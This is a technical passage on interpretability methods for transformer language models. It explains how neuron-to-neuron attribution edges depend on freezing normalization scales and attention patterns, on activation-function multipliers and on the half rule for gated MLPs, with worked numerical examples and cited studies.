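Another way to measure how much freezing the scale degrades a model is to remove the changing scale from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant close to its average value, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training to let the model adapt. On a filtered set of test documents, the final models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparable model with LayerNorm.

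They then examined direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds to a token's score by passing its output through the final LayerNorm with the scale frozen. This estimate is the same kind of quantity as a frozen edge into the output. To measure the true effect, they subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream, recomputed the scale, and recorded the change in the correct token's score. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm and 58 per cent in a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

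The zero is expected because the last step is linear without LayerNorm. The 49 per cent is more informative, but it looks hard to reconcile with the random neurons for which freezing made no significant difference. One likely reason is that a head usually writes a larger share of the stream than a single neuron does. The studies also used different measures. Stolfo and colleagues measured the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. Baroni and colleagues used raw scores, and a change of scale multiplies any amount that all the scores share. The softmax cancels that shared amount, so part of the error may not affect predictions.

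The second test examined attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Researchers had long suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error, because its derivative is zero for changes along the direction of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives an object, and patched the residual stream before each block, where the method performs especially badly. Surprisingly, removing LayerNorm did not help. The average improvement per layer, measured against the control model, was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

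The two tests are compatible. LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step between the final stream and the output scores, so it causes all of the error there. Attribution patching from an earlier layer also linearizes attention patterns and activation functions, which probably cause most of its error. The patching result comes from changes to the whole stream in one small model, so it doesn't show how much the scale matters for an edge between two neurons. It does suggest that fixing the normalization derivative alone will not make gradients reliable over long paths.

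Experiments on LayerNorm-free models also confirm how entropy neurons work. Baroni and colleagues fixed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, although these neurons' lack of effect may not be the only reason.

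The scale can also differ greatly between positions. In GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the stream at the first token is typically almost ten times as long as at other tokens. For the same activation and virtual weight, a neuron's frozen edge is therefore about a tenth as large at the first token as elsewhere. The frozen edge includes this difference but doesn't attribute any of it to whatever made the stream so long. According to Baroni and colleagues, most of the growth comes from attention in layer 3. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes a similar effect in video-generating transformers, where a single huge coordinate can dominate the scale. Amplifying that coordinate weakens what later blocks write at the same token, and erasing it strengthens it.

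### Models with extra normalization

Some newer models, such as OLMo-2 and Gemma 3, also normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. A neuron's contribution to the stream is then its activation times its output vector, divided by the scale of the whole MLP output and multiplied by the learned gain.

Leaving out this step can cause large errors. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that in OLMo-3 7B, the summed contributions of the embedding, attention heads and MLPs along a direction associated with refusing requests came to 3.05 times the true value. Multiplying each contribution by its block's frozen gain and scale makes the decomposition exact. A backward pass through the model with stop-gradients on every scale includes this factor automatically, but hand-written formulas based on Llama do not. Comparing the sum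 of the edges with the true value would expose the mistake.

### Contributing to an output and transmitting a change

Even with the right scale, an attribution to the output can have the opposite sign from the effect of changing something earlier in the model. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) reports two clear cases in small language models. The prompts stated an attribute for each of two people, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and asked about one of them. A selection score measured how strongly the model preferred that person's attribute.

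The static measure is how much a component's output adds to the selection score when the final normalization scale is frozen. For the dynamic measure, Shu made a small edit to the stream halfway through the model, along a direction that encodes how the two attributes are related, and measured how fast the selection score changed with the size of the edit. Shu then repeated the measurement while holding one component's output at its unedited value. The difference between the two measurements is the part of the change that the component transmits.

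| Component | Static contribution | Dynamic transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MLP in layer 28 | +0.286 | −0.0053 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, attention in layer 13 | −0.308 | +0.0024 |

The units differ, so only the signs can be compared. The final MLP in Qwen2.5 supports the correct selection on the unedited prompts, but the change it passes on from the edit is in the opposite direction.

This reversal can't be attributed to the frozen scale alone, because the two measures differ in other ways. The static measure describes a level, while the dynamic one describes a response to a particular edit. For example, a component that writes 4 − x contributes +3 when x is 1, but increasing x decreases its output. The dynamic measure also includes everything between the edit and the component, as well as the component's own nonlinearities, whereas the static measure starts from the component's output.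 In the Llama case, three later layers can react to what the component transmits, but the static measure counts only what the component writes directly to the final stream.

Shu's control experiment supports this reading. Freezing the final scale changed the overall effect of the edit from 0.0052 to 0.0061 in Qwen2.5 and from −0.0074 to −0.0077 in Llama 3.2, without changing its sign in either model. The control covers the total effect and several groups of paths, but not the two components in the table, and it leaves the normalization inside the model free to change. Still, it suggests that the final scale affects the size of the response more than its direction. Predicting whether a change further upstream would push a target up or down requires knowing how the source would respond, as well as the sign of its frozen edge.

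## What does freezing the attention pattern leave out?

Freezing the attention pattern leaves out a source neuron's influence on where each head attends. The edge still measures what a head carries from one token to another, but with the attention pattern held fixed. When a task depends on where heads attend, as in picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, the graph can miss the most important step.

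### Three ways into a head

For a head at token t, which can attend to any token s up to and including t, the score, attention weight and output are:

score(t, s) = query(t) · key(s)

A(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σₖ exp(score(t, k))

output(t) = W_O Σₛ A(t, s) value(s)

(The first line omits a constant divisor that most models apply to the scores.) A neuron at token s can change the output through the value vector, which determines what the head moves, or through the key vector, which helps determine where the head attends. A neuron at token t can also change the query vector. For a small change,

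change in output(t) = W_O Σₛ [A(t, s) × change in value(s) + change in A(t, s) × value(s)]

Freezing keeps the first product, which is the value path, and sets the second to zero, which removes the query and key paths.

Freezing the attention pattern is standard practice. The RelP rules of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, as do the attribution graphs in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

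With one attention layer between them, the frozen edge between neurons at different tokens is a sum over heads:

E = (a / cₛ) Σₕ Aₕ(t, s) (û · Mₕ o)

Here cₛ is the normalization scale at the source's token, Mₕ is the product of head h's output and value matrices, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the frozen-path formula.

An edge weight summed over heads can be small even when individual heads have strong effects, because their contributions can cancel. In the earlier toy model, neuron A's edge through the only head was −1.6. If the scales stayed the same, a second head that gave A's token an attention weight of 0.5 and copied vectors unchanged would contribute +2.0, so the total edge would be only 0.4.

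When several attention layers lie between two neurons, the edge also includes chains in which one head passes information to another. A backward pass gives only the chains' total contribution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that there are too many chains to easily work out each one's contribution.

Freezing also leaves out more routes as the number of layers grows. A route through one head in each of two layers can enter each head through its values, keys or queries, which makes nine combinations. Freezing keeps only the combination that uses the values both times. It leaves out, for example, a route in which one head copies information to a token and a later head uses it as part of that token's key. The backward pass from the target doesn't follow this route because it stops at the later head's attention pattern.

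### A saturated head

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The target neuron reads a value of 1 from the first token and 0 from the second, so the head contributes 0.99 to the target's pre-activation. The two tokens' attention scores differ by ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. A single source neuron created this whole gap by writing to the first token's key, and it has no effect on the values.

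| Measure of the source's influence | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen edge | Attention pattern held constant | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 4.595 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Removal effect | 0.99 − 0.50 | 0.49 |

Without the source, the two scores are equal and each token gets a weight of 0.5, so the head's contribution falls to 0.5. The frozen edge misses this effect completely, and the gradient recovers less than a tenth of it.

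The gradient is so small because the softmax is saturated. Let v be the value that the target reads from a token, and v̄ the average of these values over all tokens, weighted by attention. The derivative of the head's contribution with respect to that token's score is

derivative = A × (v − v̄)

In the example, this derivative is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0099. The weight is already close to its maximum of 1, so a small change in the score hardly affects it. The derivative would be 0.25 if the two scores were equal, and it falls as the gap between them widens. Its average over gaps from 0 to 4.595 is 0.107, almost eleven times its value at 4.595. Multiplying the derivative at 4.595 by the whole gap therefore greatly underestimates the change in the weight.

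Gradient times activation can also overestimate a source's effect. Suppose another neuron lowers the first token's score by 4.595, so that the two scores are equal and the derivative is 0.25. Gradient times activation now gives 1.15 for the original source, which is more than the head could ever contribute. Removing the source would lower the first token's weight from 0.5 to 0.01, again a change of 0.49.

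### The case for freezing

Freezing the pattern keeps the edges additive. In the example, the value-path contributions add up to exactly 0.99. If we unfreeze the pattern and use gradient times activation, the sources of the key get a further 0.045 in total, and the sources of the query get the same amount, because the score is a product of the query and key. The sum is now 1.08, which is more than the head contributed.

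The effects of removing each neuron don't sum to the contribution either. Deleting the neuron that wrote the value of 1 lowers the contribution by 0.99, and deleting the neuron that wrote the key lowers it by 0.49, for a total of 1.48. The contribution depends on both neurons, so any rule for dividing it between them is partly a convention. Freezing the attention pattern assigns the whole contribution to the neuron that wrote the value.

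Frozen edges also change less when the input changes. If the score gap in the example grew from 4.595 to 5.595, the larger attention weight would rise from 0.990 to 0.996, and a frozen edge on the value path would grow by less than 1 per cent. But the derivative of that weight with respect to the score would fall by almost two-thirds, from 0.0099 to 0.0037. A route through several heads multiplies such derivatives, so small changes in the input could greatly change an edge that included query and key paths.

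### When attention is the key step

The disadvantage is clearest when the model's main task is deciding where to attend. Kamath and colleagues studied several such prompts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features as nodes. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model correctly follows with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output. The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right token to copy.

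Freezing the attention pattern leaves out the effect that features have through the keys. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active at the "Sally" token, and they raise that token's attention score in the heads that copy the name. Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. The prediction therefore depended on these features' paths through the keys, even though the frozen edges along those paths are zero by definition.

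They had to change so many heads, probably because other heads compensate by attending to tokens they would otherwise have ignored. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same result. Freezing patterns during an intervention can therefore make a source look more important, even though freezing them when computing an edge weight leaves out part of the source's influence.

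A frozen graph can also point to the wrong cause. In one example, the model has to classify "The color of a banana is yellow" as true or false. The "banana" token gives strong input to a feature for plausible properties when the color is "yellow", and to a feature for discordant statements when it is "red". Many of the source features are generic noun features, which don't explain why the model gives opposite answers.

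Different heads carry the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The colour features act through the queries, so freezing the attention pattern leaves out their effect on which group attends. When Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the "yellow" signal in these queries with "red", attention shifted from one group of heads to the other, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

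These experiments use learned features, but the problem doesn't depend on the type of node. A neuron that affects the target only through keys or queries has no edge to it when the attention pattern is frozen, whatever the neuron's activation.

### Recomputing the softmax

One remedy is to recompute the attention weights instead of relying on their gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, developed this as a correction to attribution patching. They call the corrected method AtP\*. For every query or key, it follows three steps:

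1. Replace the query or key with its value from another prompt.
2. Recompute the softmax to find the new attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In the two-token example, zeroing the source's contribution to the key changes the attention weights by −0.49 and +0.49. The gradients of the head's output with respect to these weights are the values, 1 and 0, so the estimate is −0.49. This equals the removal effect exactly, because the head's output is linear in its attention weights. In a full model, the estimate is approximate, because it linearizes everything after the softmax.

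Computing the correction for all queries and keys together takes less than two extra forward passes. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. On one set of prompts, ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys low although their true effects were large. Many of these errors involved large changes in attention, as would be expected if saturation caused them. The correction removed many of the errors and accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

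Their second correction deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a neuron changes the output by +1.00 directly and by −0.98 through later components. The total is 0.02, but overestimating the indirect effect by 2 per cent would make it almost zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Of the three clearest cases this recovered among MLP nodes, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. Direct edges avoid cancellation with routes through other neurons, but unfreezing attention could introduce cancellation within a single edge, because the value path may raise the target while the key path lowers it.

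Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of whole queries and keys on the model's output, but the same calculation works for one neuron at one key position. If removing the neuron lowers that position's score by δ, its attention weight changes from A to

A′ = A e^(−δ) / (1 − A + A e^(−δ))

and the head's contribution to the target falls by (A − A′)(v − v_rest), where v_rest is the weighted average of the values at the other positions. In the example, this gives (0.99 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = 0.49. A neuron at the query position changes all the scores at once, so it needs a new softmax. Each calculation is cheap, but the results for different neurons don't add up, so one backward pass can't compute them all as it does for frozen edges.

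### Attention self-repair

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when two tokens supply the same information. Edin and colleagues give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other token, so the output doesn't change. The gradient with respect to either score is also zero, because both values equal the attention-weighted average. Only removing both scores lowers the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

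They also looked for it in real models. For heads in which several tokens contributed substantially, they removed the two largest scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. To keep other components from compensating, they measured only the change within the attention step, without rerunning the whole model.

GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores before the softmax and makes the weights more even. In the saturated example, the weights used for the gradient become 0.909 and 0.091, and their product rises from 0.0099 to 0.083. Multiplying by the score gap gives 0.38, or 0.19 if the gradient also includes the factor of one-half from the temperature. Both figures are closer to the removal effect of 0.49 than the original 0.045 is.

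The change also helps with self-repair if some attention goes to a token with a different value. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the derivative for each of the first two scores rises from about 0.005 to 0.031, before any factor of one-half. If every token had the same value, the derivative would correctly stay at zero at any temperature, because where the head attended wouldn't affect its output.

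GIM adds this gradient to the frozen scales and divided gradients described earlier. In the same tests on input tokens, the full method had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset. For instance, freezing both attention and normalization had lowered comprehensiveness to 0.21 on FEVER with Llama 3.1 8B, while GIM reached 0.69. The methods differ in more than their treatment of attention, so freezing the pattern can't account for the whole gap.

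In a more informative comparison that added the softmax change last, the change further improved the results for most models, especially Gemma 2 2B and the Llama models, but sometimes made them worse for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues could not explain this exception or show that correcting self-repair caused the improvement in the other models. They also chose the temperature using results from Gemma 2 2B on two of the test datasets.

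In tests that scored internal representations in Llama 3.2 1B, GIM did significantly better than the softmax correction from AtP\* in the early layers. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, had a slight advantage in the middle and late layers. None of these tests measured edges between neurons.

For such edges, the choice between the two methods depends on how the edge weight will be used. When two tokens are redundant, AtP\* correctly predicts that changing one key will have no effect, while GIM may give both keys credit because both were contributing before the intervention.

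### Explaining the scores

Another approach is to leave the edges frozen and explain the attention scores separately. The query and the key are both linear functions of the residual stream once the scales are frozen. If the stream is a sum of components, the score is a sum over pairs, with one member at the query token and the other at the key token:

score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (oᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K oⱼ) / (cₜ cₛ) + other terms

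When the expansion is over neurons, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations and oᵢ and oⱼ are their output vectors. The other terms come from embeddings, biases and earlier attention layers. Kamath and colleagues use the same expansion with features from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that express the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions and an error term.

The pairs can show several reasons why the model attends to one token. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to complete a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" match key features for the token after "Mary". Query and key features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. The cross terms between these two groups are weak, so the model seems to combine two independent clues.

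Listing every pair of query-side and key-side neurons isn't practical. Ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain 143,360 neurons per token, so a single attention score has about 20 billion pairs. But if we hold the query fixed, the score is linear in the key, and one backward pass gives every key-side neuron's contribution. A second pass with the key fixed does the same for the query side. A neuron graph could therefore include important attention scores as extra targets.

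A token's score only partly explains how much attention it gets, because the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A token can gain attention because something lowered the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can see this inhibition in their data but still have to search for it by hand. Decomposing the difference between a token's score and the average score of the others partly accounts for this competition, and the difference is still a sum over pairs.

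Other work looks for simpler structure in the queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces and attributes attention scores to them. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies low-dimensional signals with a provable causal relation to the attention pattern, and uses them to find a circuit for a prompt in a single forward pass.

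Connecting attention scores to edges also requires knowing which heads carry each edge. Kamath and colleagues avoid long chains of heads by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. They record how much each head contributes. But the edges now pass through whole MLPs instead of transcoders, so they are no longer linear and may hold only near the current input.

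### Turning attention into nodes

A replacement model can also break attention into smaller units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a substitute for each attention layer, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at once. Each head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. The aim is to separate functions that the original heads mix together.

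In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these units with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models, according to the news list for its *Llamascopium* software. The interpretability site Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Each attention unit is a node, with a list of the single features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. A reader can trace what the unit moved and why it attended to a particular token.

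The substitute has to match the original layer closely for this to be useful. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described the results of earlier replacements for attention layers as somewhat messy and suggested that poor optimization was the most likely reason. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that put features into the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

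Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens and continue training with a penalty on open gates, while keeping the loss near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components.

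Sparser attention makes it easier to see which heads carry an edge, because fewer of them contribute. But edges computed with frozen attention still omit the query and key paths, and the resulting graph describes the retrained model, which may not solve a task the same way as the original.

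## How are activation functions and gates turned into multipliers?

Edges from the frozen-path formula end at the target's pre-activation. To extend them to the activation, researchers replace the activation function with a number that multiplies its input. This multiplier can be the function's slope at the current input or the ratio of its output to its input, and one choice sometimes deletes an edge that the other keeps. Gated neurons also need a rule for sharing a product between its two factors.

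### Where the activation function enters

An edge starts at the source neuron's activation, so the source's own activation function doesn't affect the edge weight. The target's activation function affects it unless the edge ends at the target's pre-activation, as in the graphs of Mazur and colleagues. The activation functions of neurons in between matter only for total effects.

If a source contributes e to the pre-activation z of an ungated target, its edge to the target's activation is m × e, where m is the multiplier. Every source shares the same m, so the rule for setting m can't change the relative sizes of the edges into one target. It can change comparisons between targets, and a multiplier of zero sets all of a target's incoming edges to zero. In a total effect, each neuron along a path has its own multiplier, so the rule also affects which paths appear important.

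### The slope and the ratio

The local derivative uses the slope f′(z) as the multiplier, while the ratio rule uses f(z)/z. SiLU is z times σ(z), so its ratio is σ(z). GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is z times Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so its ratio is Φ(z). In code, the ratio rule is a stop-gradient on σ(z) or Φ(z).

| z | ReLU slope | ReLU ratio | GELU slope | GELU ratio | SiLU slope | SiLU ratio |
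|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.012 | 0.001 | −0.088 | 0.047 |
| −1.278 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.101 | 0.000 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.085 | 0.977 | 1.091 | 0.881 |

For ReLU, the derivative and the ratio rule agree everywhere except at zero, where neither is defined. For SiLU at z = 2, they differ by about a fifth. Near z = −1.278, SiLU reaches its lowest point and its slope is almost zero, so the derivative shrinks every edge into the neuron to almost zero, while the ratio rule keeps each edge at 0.218 of its size. At more negative z, the slope is negative and the ratio is positive, so the two rules give edges opposite signs.

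The next table compares both rules with the effect of removing a source, for two SiLU neurons without biases. Each neuron has two sources.

| Neuron's pre-activation | Source's contribution | Derivative edge | Ratio edge | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.272 | 2.642 | 2.031 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.091 | −0.881 | −1.096 |
| −1.278 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | −0.067 |
| −1.278 | −2.278 | 0.000 | −0.496 | −1.010 |

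The ratio edges add up to each neuron's activation, 1.762 and −0.278, while the derivative edges add up to 2.182 and zero. But this additivity doesn't always make the ratio rule better at predicting the effect of removing a source. The derivative is almost exact for the source that contributes −1 to the first neuron. In the second neuron, the ratio rule gives the strong inhibitory source a nonzero edge, but that edge is only half of the removal effect, and the other source's edge has the wrong sign.

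Multiplying the input by the derivative and adding a constant can also reproduce the whole activation. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) replaces each activation function with its tangent line, whose slope is the derivative and whose intercept is the constant. For SiLU at z = 2, the line is 1.091z − 0.420. At z = −1.278, the line is flat with an intercept of −0.278, so the constant accounts for the entire activation and the sources for none of it.

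### The ratio as an average slope

The ratio rule is also a slope, averaged between zero and the current input:

∫₀¹ f′(αz) dα = (f(z) − f(0)) / z

If f(0) = 0, the average slope of f between 0 and z is f(z)/z. SiLU's slope rises from 0.5 to 1.091 between 0 and 2, averaging 0.881. Between 0 and −1.278, it falls from 0.5 to almost zero, averaging 0.218. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies this average by the input, so for a single input it gives the same result as the ratio rule.

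The ratio f(x)/x stays bounded near x = 0 only if f(0) = 0. The logistic function returns about 0.5 at x = 0.01, so its ratio there is about 50. ReLU, GELU and SiLU are all zero at x = 0, and their ratios stay between 0 and 1.

The equivalence also holds when z is a sum of contributions. If they all grow from zero in proportion, each source's attribution is its contribution times the same average slope. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) used integrated gradients this way to measure how much each input token contributes to a token's vector after a layer. It applied them in feed-forward blocks, which combine an MLP with the residual connection and normalization around it. Earlier work of this kind had left out the MLP, because the activation of a sum is not the sum of the activations.

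Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integrals numerically. For an ungated MLP, the formula above gives the answer with a single division, so their method and the ratio rule agree up to numerical error. They contrast their exact decomposition with *DecompX* (2023), which they say uses a coarse linear approximation of the activation function. But a line through the origin and the neuron's current point gives the same contributions as the integral, so a linear approximation can be exact here.

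Attention mixes information from other tokens into the vector that reaches the MLP. Each MLP neuron has its own multiplier, so the MLP can amplify some of these tokens' contributions and weaken others. In the third layer of GPT-2, for instance, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the MLP strengthened the contribution of "rather" to the vector at "than". To measure the overall change, they ranked the contributions between tokens before and after the MLP and subtracted the correlation between the two rankings from 1. The result averaged 0.15 across layers in GPT-2 and 0.21 in BERT-base.

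They also compared integrated gradients with Shapley values, which average a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. On ten short inputs to a very small BERT model, the two methods gave similar results. For a 15-token input, each way of computing Shapley values took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

### Gated neurons and the half rule

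A gated neuron has a gate pre-activation g and an up-projection u, and its activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u

Applying the ratio rule to SiLU treats σ(g) as a constant s, so h becomes s × g × u. Because g and u both still depend on the input, gradient times input counts the activation twice, as Arora and colleagues show.

Let n be the normalized residual stream. Without biases, g and u are both linear in n, so doubling n doubles each of them and quadruples their product. More generally,

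h(αn) = α² h(n)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives

Σᵢ nᵢ (∂h/∂nᵢ) = 2h(n)

By Euler's theorem for a homogeneous function of degree 2, gradient times input, summed over all coordinates, equals twice the activation. The half rule divides the gradient through the product by two, so the sum equals the activation. Frozen normalization and attention are linear, so they don't need this correction.

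For example, if g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 1.762 × 3 = 5.285.

| Branch | Gradient times input | With the half rule | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 5.285 | 2.642 | 5.285 |
| Up-projection | 5.285 | 2.642 | 5.285 |
| Sum | 10.57 | 5.285 | 10.57 |

Setting either branch to zero removes the whole activation, because the branches are multiplied together. Each branch's unhalved contribution correctly matches this effect. The half rule makes the two contributions sum to the activation, but each is then only half the effect of removing that branch.

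For an individual source that contributes p to the gate and q to the up-projection, the edge is

E = (h/2) × (p/g + q/u)

The source's share of the neuron is therefore the average of its shares of the two branches, and these can cancel. If p = 1 and q = −1.5 in the example, the shares are +0.5 and −0.5, and the edge is zero. Removing the source would still change g to 1 and u to 4.5, which would lower the activation by 1.995, from 5.285 to 3.290.

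In a model where every MLP is gated, halving scales all direct edges equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Halving matters more for total effects, because without it every gated neuron on a route doubles the route's contribution. A route through three intermediate neurons would then look eight times too strong compared with a direct one.

### The rules as relevance propagation

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods for explaining a network's output. LRP passes an output score, called relevance, backward through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance among the inputs while keeping the total the same. In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution.

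For an activation function, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes a neuron's relevance from its activation to its pre-activation unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives this rule and notes that early implementations for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

The identity rule and the ratio rule are the same operation in different terms. In gradient form, relevance is a value multiplied by its modified gradient, so an activation f(z) with modified gradient G has relevance f(z) × G. The identity rule passes this relevance to z unchanged, so the modified gradient at z must be G × f(z)/z, which is the ratio rule.

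*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to attention. It divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product, such as the attention weights and the values. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient version that takes one backward pass with modified derivatives and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collected the rules for transformers that RelP draws on:

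| Operation | Rule | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LN-rule | Freeze the normalization scale |
| GELU or SiLU | Identity rule | Freeze Φ(z) or σ(z) |
| Linear layer | 0-rule, ε-rule or γ-rule | See below |
| Attention | AH-rule | Freeze the attention pattern |
| Multiplicative gate | Half rule | Halve the gradient |

For linear layers, the 0-rule is ordinary gradient times input. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator of each input's share, which reduces noise and makes the explanation sparser. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Arora and colleagues use plain gradients for linear layers.

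The code implements the half rule by replacing a product xy with 0.5xy plus a detached copy of 0.5xy. The value is still xy, but only half of the gradient passes through. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates in their MLPs, so the rule is unnecessary there.

RelP assigns half of a product's contribution to each branch in a gated MLP, but all of it to the values in an attention head.

### Is an equal split a finding or a convention?

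The half rule is a reasonable convention, but it gives each branch exactly half of the activation on every input, so the equal totals can't be evidence about what the network is doing.

Integrated gradients from zero also splits the frozen product s × g × u equally between the two branches. Shapley values, with the gate and the up-projection as the two contributors, give the same split because neither branch produces anything when the other is zero. The Shapley result holds even if σ(g) isn't frozen.

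Other additive methods divide the same activation differently. If SiLU isn't frozen, integrated gradients from zero assigns 2.94 to the gate and 2.34 to the up-projection in the example, because SiLU grows more than proportionally with its input. Golden's method gives the up-projection all 5.285. All these methods are additive, so additivity isn't a reason to prefer one split over another.

An equal split can also depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computed as (2 × 3) × 4, repeated halving assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. Computed as 2 × (3 × 4), it assigns 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero removes all 24. The paper reports a similar problem in small attention networks without a softmax, trained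 on images of handwritten digits, where two equivalent ways of ordering the multiplications gave different attributions.

Gated neurons have the same ambiguity if σ(g) isn't frozen, because the activation is then a product of g, σ(g) and u. Grouping σ(g) with g gives each branch 2.642. Grouping σ(g) with u gives the gate 3.96 and the up-projection 1.32, if σ(g)'s share counts towards the gate. Freezing σ(g) avoids the problem because only two factors then share the product, but freezing it is also a convention.

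Comparing relevance scores with the effects of interventions could give a reason to prefer one split. You et al. compared LRP scores for BERT's input tokens with the effects of removing those tokens, on two sets of reviews. Scores that assigned all the relevance in attention to the values matched the removal effects better than scores from the rules in *AttnLRP*, especially in the middle and late layers. However, the two methods also handle the softmax differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equal split. It also doesn't test gated MLPs.

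The two branches of a gated MLP may also have different roles. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) labels the gate's output "activation" and the up-projection "content", which suggests an analogy with the attention pattern and the values. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) supports such a distinction with an experiment on small language models. In MLPs that weaken a signal associated with truth, the experiment replaced either the gate's output or the up-projection at the last token with its average over a pair of prompts. In every model with a suitable gate, replacing the up-projection restored two to eight times as much of the signal as replacing the gate's output did.

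This is consistent with the equal removal effects in the worked example, because the experiment used a different baseline. Setting either branch to zero removes the whole activation, but replacing a branch with its average over two prompts removes only what differs between them. If the gate is 2 on both prompts but the up-projection rises from 1 to 3, the up-projection accounts for the entire change in the neuron's activation.

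## Should an edge measure sensitivity, contribution or the effect of removal?

The rules for freezing and for activation functions determine the slope between two neurons, which is the change in the target's activation per unit of the source's activation. An edge weight can be the slope itself, the slope times the source's activation, or the change in the target when an experimenter removes the source. The choice can change which source has the largest edge weight.

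### One target, three rankings

Let s be the source's activation and t the target's. With zero as the baseline, the candidates are:

- Jacobian edge = ∂t/∂s
- gradient-times-activation edge = s × ∂t/∂s
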